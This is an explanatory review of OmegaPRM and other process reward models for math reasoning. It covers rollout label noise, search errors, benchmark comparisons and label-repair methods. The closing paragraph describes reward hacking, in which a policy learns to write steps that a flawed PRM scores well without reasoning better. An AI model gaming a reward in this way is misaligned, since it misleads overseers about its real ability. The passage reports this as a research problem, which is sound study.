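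The results with Gemma 2 suggest that the source of the training solutions still matters. Luo and colleagues describe only one OmegaPRM dataset, with solutions apparently written by Gemini Pro. If so, none of the PRMs had trained on Gemma 2's solutions. OmegaPRM's lead on MATH500 is smaller with Gemma 2 than with Gemini Pro, at 1.0 points instead of 1.8 over PRM800K and 0.8 instead of 2.2 over the public Math-Shepherd data. These differences amount to only a few problems, so they are weak evidence. OmegaPRM also leads on GSM8K, although its training questions came only from MATH, while Math-Shepherd's came from both MATH and GSM8K.

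Peiyi Wang and colleagues had already found that their automatically labelled dataset, Math-Shepherd, trained a better PRM than PRM800K for choosing among MATH solutions from open models. They attributed this to their dataset being four times larger and to differences between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those of their own models. They warned that these differences might make PRM800K unsuitable for their models, so the comparison could not show how errors in their own labels affected the results. In Google's tests, where neither dataset matched the model generating the solutions, PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd and PRM800K performed almost equally on MATH500. Both groups called for a full comparison of human and automatic labels.

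### Public versions of OmegaPRM

Luo and colleagues mention no release of code, labels or trained models, so other researchers have had to rebuild the method. For *OpenR*, Jun Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models, to collect over 500,000 labelled prefixes, which they cleaned down to about 150,000. Their printed formula for Q gives longer rollouts a higher score, while OmegaPRM penalises them, though this may be a misprint.

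Math-psa is a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a mixture of OmegaPRM-labelled data, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. In best-of-N selection on MATH500, it beat a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd at every number of samples tested. Because the training data was mixed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the OmegaPRM labels.

*MM-PRM*, described on its project page as an open implementation of OmegaPRM, is a cleaner test because all its labels come from the OmegaPRM procedure. The researchers fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B, an open model that accepts images, and used the resulting model, MM-Policy, to produce the labels. The PRM chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem in five collections of problems with images. It also chose among solutions from the much larger InternVL2.5-78B, which was not used to make the labels.

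| Problems | MM-Policy, random pick | MM-Policy, PRM's pick | InternVL2.5-78B, random pick | InternVL2.5-78B, PRM's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-K12 (school problems) | 33.9% | 42.8% | 42.2% | 48.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 24.0% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| MathVista | 62.9% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| MathVerse | 43.0% | 46.3% | 50.2% | 54.5% |
| MathVision | 21.7% | 27.1% | 31.5% | 33.3% |

The PRM helped on all five collections, including when used with a model almost ten times the size of the one that produced its labels. But the baseline is a random pick from the 16 solutions, and *MM-PRM* gives no figures for majority voting. In Google's results on MATH500, majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement over a single attempt, so the PRM probably adds less to a simple vote than these gains suggest.

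The gains also depend on how the step scores are combined into one score per solution. The table uses the mean odds, the average of p/(1 − p) over the step scores p. On OlympiadBench with the original InternVL2.5-8B, this method picked a correct solution 15.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a random pick and 2.0% for the product of the step scores, which Luo and colleagues used.

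## How far the labels can be trusted

A rollout tests whether the policy can still reach the right answer from a prefix, rather than whether the prefix's last step is correct. This produces a false negative when every rollout from a correct step fails, and a false positive when a rollout from a wrong step succeeds because the policy corrects the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it.

Both errors are common when success rates are low. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer from a correct prefix 10% of the time. Eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the prefix is labelled 0 in 43% of cases. If the policy also recovers from a wrong prefix 10% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds in 57% of cases, and the prefix is then labelled correct. More rollouts make the first error rarer but the second more common.

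| Rollouts per prefix | Correct prefix labelled 0 | Wrong prefix labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

Changing the number of rollouts can't fix both errors, because the correct prefix and the wrong one have the same success rate. Soft labels don't separate them either, because both prefixes get 0.1 on average. That is about right for the wrong prefix but far too low for the correct one.

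Luo and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by dropping questions that the policy solved in all or none of 32 attempts, but they acknowledged that this could not remove all the noise. A question that the policy solves 3% of the time has a 62% chance of passing this filter. If a correct first step leaves the success rate at 3%, there is a 78% chance that eight rollouts from it will all fail.

### How one wrong label misleads the search

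In the eight-step example, the first error is at step 7, and the search begins by testing step 4, where the estimate is 0.25. If the true success rate there is also 25%, all eight rollouts fail about 10% of the time. When that happens, the search looks for the error in steps 1 to 4 and never tests steps 5 to 8. If the tests at steps 2 and 3 succeed, it labels step 4 as the first error, even though that step is correct, and leaves the real error at step 7 unlabelled.

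A false positive can make the search place the error too late. Suppose the error is at step 3, but one rollout from step 4 recovers and reaches the correct answer. The search moves to the later half, where every prefix contains the error. It might settle on step 6, where the policy no longer recovers, and count steps 1 to 5 as correct. The search always returns some position, because the complete solution has a wrong answer.

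Brute force would make the same mistake at step 4, but positive estimates at steps 5 and 6 would reveal the contradiction. Binary search skips those rollouts, but it also has fewer chances to go wrong. In the original example, a program that checks steps in order and stops at the first zero has to test six correct prefixes, while binary search tests only two. It is therefore not obvious which method locates errors more accurately.

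### Checks against human labels

Luo and colleagues listed label noise as a limitation and said its precise effect on the PRM was uncertain. They also noted that the method still needs people to supply the questions and known answers. Without a known answer, a program can't count successful rollouts, so the method doesn't extend directly to open-ended tasks.

Before OmegaPRM appeared, Peiyi Wang and colleagues checked their own rollout labels by annotating 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels matched the human judgements on 86% of steps. Adding rollouts lowered this agreement, which they attributed to false positives, but brought soft labels closer to the human labels.

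This evidence is encouraging but limited. The check covered only 160 steps, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. GSM8K problems are easy, so false negatives should be rare on them. The check also used a model ten times the size of the one that labelled the Math-Shepherd dataset.

Agreement is much lower on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with human labels from the PRM800K test set and found 61% to 67% agreement. Larger models did no better. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong one.

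*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where the misplaced labels fall, using ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error or confirmed that there was none. When rollouts placed the error too early, it was usually on a problem the model rarely solved. Labels that came too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved in the case of a strong Qwen mathematics model, but were spread more evenly for a Llama model. On problems that the models usually solved, most labels were near the true error but often a little late.

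### The Qwen team's comparison

The largest test of rollout labels came from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from three sources: eight rollouts per step, a language model that read each solution and judged every step, and the human annotators of PRM800K.

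They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, which draws 400 solutions from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The score, F1, combines two accuracies. If a PRM finds the exact first error in a share a of the faulty solutions and accepts a share b of the correct ones, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that accepts everything has a = 0 and scores 0. The table also gives average accuracy in best-of-8 selection on seven other test sets, where majority voting scored 66.2%.

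| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels did best on GSM8K and worst on every harder benchmark. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them accepted only 41% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 13% of the faulty ones. The human labels in PRM800K did much better there, even though they cover only MATH problems. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the fairest because both labelled the same solutions, whereas PRM800K has different problems, and a different model wrote its solutions.

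The order is reversed on best-of-8, which counts only final answers. A policy often reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of correct-answer solutions by hand and found that such steps became more common as problems got harder. A PRM that detects the faulty step gives the solution a low score, and may do worse on best-of-8 as a result. A PRM trained on rollouts predicts whether the answer will be right, which is closer to what best-of-8 measures.

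ProcessBench allows a more direct test because it includes 521 solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step. A PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd data found the first error in an average of 3.8% of these solutions across the four collections, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K. But the reversal is small. The three PRMs differ by only one percentage point on best-of-8, where none beat majority voting, while their F1 scores differ by as much as 16 points.

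Luo and colleagues based their main comparison of OmegaPRM with PRM800K on final answers, so their PRM could do better in that comparison and still be worse at finding mistakes.

### Hard labels and the score of the last step

Zhang and colleagues labelled every step by brute force, so their study tests the Monte Carlo estimate that OmegaPRM shares with Math-Shepherd, but not OmegaPRM's tree search. That search favours wrong rollouts from points where the policy usually reaches the right answer. False negatives should be rarer at those points, but false positives may be more common if the policy is good at correcting its own mistakes.

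OmegaPRM's binary search accepts a prefix if even one rollout succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed, and results on both tests got worse as the requirement rose. This supports OmegaPRM's rule, at least for labels based on eight rollouts.

Their findings on soft labels, which Luo and colleagues preferred for training, are less favourable. With 3 million samples, soft and hard labels performed about equally well. The researchers then kept only the 1.5 million samples where the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, a method they call consensus filtering. On these samples, hard labels did substantially better. They argue that a soft label below 1 for a correct step blurs the difference between correct and incorrect steps, and that noise had hidden this effect in the unfiltered data. Luo and colleagues had no such filter, so their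 preference for soft labels doesn't contradict this result.

The study also casts doubt on Luo and colleagues' method of multiplying step scores. For PRMs trained on rollout labels, best-of-8 worked better with the last step's score alone than with the product or minimum of the step scores. The product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Each score from a PRM trained on rollout labels is a forecast of the final outcome, and the last forecast is based on the whole solution. Using only the last score might therefore have improved OmegaPRM's results, but it would also have made the PRM work much like an ORM.

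### A direct test of OmegaPRM

Researchers at Peking University included OmegaPRM among the baselines in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which proposes the LCA method. LCA trains a PRM without rollouts, using only whether each final answer is right. During training, it combines the step scores so that the steps that look most faulty count most towards the score for the whole solution.

The table gives results for PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best-of-N column shows MATH500 accuracy averaged over three policies, each with 8, 32 and 64 solutions per problem. Majority voting averaged 50.2%.

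| Method | Correct solutions accepted | First errors found | Average F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 91.3–97.4% | 4.2–42.5% | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| OmegaPRM | 46.1–51.0% | 11.5–41.1% | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| LCA | 84.6–91.7% | 11.3–51.2% | 40.2 | 55.2% |

OmegaPRM found more errors than Math-Shepherd on the three harder parts of ProcessBench's four, but it rejected about half of the correct solutions. In best-of-N, it did worse than both majority voting and Math-Shepherd in all nine combinations of policy and sample size. With a smaller Llama model as the base, its F1 was again slightly higher than Math-Shepherd's, at 25.3 against 21.8.

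This test used a reconstruction of OmegaPRM because no official code was available. The researchers used the OpenR implementation and Math-Shepherd's problems, and replaced Gemini Pro with a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llemma. They also doubled the rollouts per estimate to 16 and the searches per question to 200. The reconstruction produced about as much data as Math-Shepherd, so the test doesn't reflect OmegaPRM's advantage of generating more labels with the same amount of computation.

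The researchers may have hurt OmegaPRM's best-of-N results by scoring each solution by its lowest step score. They described this as the original method, but Luo and colleagues had used the product of the step scores. The lowest score had also worked poorly with soft labels in *MM-PRM*, perhaps because one low score on a correct but difficult step gives a good solution a low score overall.

OmegaPRM rejected many correct solutions on ProcessBench, and the scoring rule can't explain this. The researchers counted a step as wrong if it scored below 0.4, a threshold they chose because it gave the best F1 on the MATH part. A weak rollout model may be part of the cause, since it would give low soft labels to many correct steps. Another possible cause is the training data. OmegaPRM searches wrong solutions and stops at the first error, so its PRM may have been trained on few complete correct solutions.

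The result is therefore good evidence that OmegaPRM's advantage doesn't automatically carry over to other models and settings, but weaker evidence about Google's own PRM. Math-psa, a public model trained partly on OmegaPRM labels, did better in another test. Ding and colleagues had it choose among eight solutions from a Qwen mathematics model on four problem sets. It averaged 69.0%, compared with 68.7% for majority voting and 69.3% for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

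### Repairing the labels

Ding and colleagues proposed a correction for false negatives that needs no outside judge. They divide the estimate for a prefix by the model's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and still succeeds 10% of the time after the first step, the corrected label is 1 instead of 0.1. Rollouts often place errors slightly late, so Ding and colleagues use the corrected soft labels only close to the apparent error and hard labels for earlier steps. Their best PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

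The Peking University researchers got only 29.1 with the same method. They applied it to Math-Shepherd's solutions with rollouts from the Llemma-based model, while Ding and colleagues used newer Qwen and Llama models, so the correction may depend heavily on which models write and complete the solutions.

Xie and colleagues first addressed false positives. They used a language model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being tested, and counted the rollout as a failure if it does. This raised the PRM's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the PRM several times, replacing labels that were very different from the PRM's own scores with those scores, which raised F1 to 57.4.

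Ma and colleagues' adaptive search makes soft labels more precise, but a precise estimate of the policy's success rate can still be a poor guide to whether a step is correct. The open model GLM-4-9B solved 76.2% of MATH500 with their PRM guiding the search. They state that their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, so the PRM may have trained on some of the test problems.

### What developers did with PRMs

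The Qwen team stopped relying on rollouts alone. For the PRMs it released in January 2025, it used consensus filtering with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting on all seven best-of-8 test sets. Much of this gain probably came from the judge's knowledge, passed to the smaller PRM through the filtered labels.

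Even so, the gain in final answers was modest. The 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 69.3% on best-of-8, compared with 68.9% for Qwen's ORM of the same size. The team also found that a general reasoning model could outperform its PRMs at finding errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to check solutions, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the larger Qwen PRM.

PRMs can also supply rewards for training a policy, which Luo and colleagues didn't try. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used their PRM to reward each step during reinforcement learning. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM rewarded only the finished solution.

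A policy trained with a PRM can learn to write steps that score well without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. Label errors make this easier, because a PRM that approves certain wrong steps will reward the policy for producing them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* still describes reward hacking as an open problem in 2026. Xie and colleagues credit outcome rewards with much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning.
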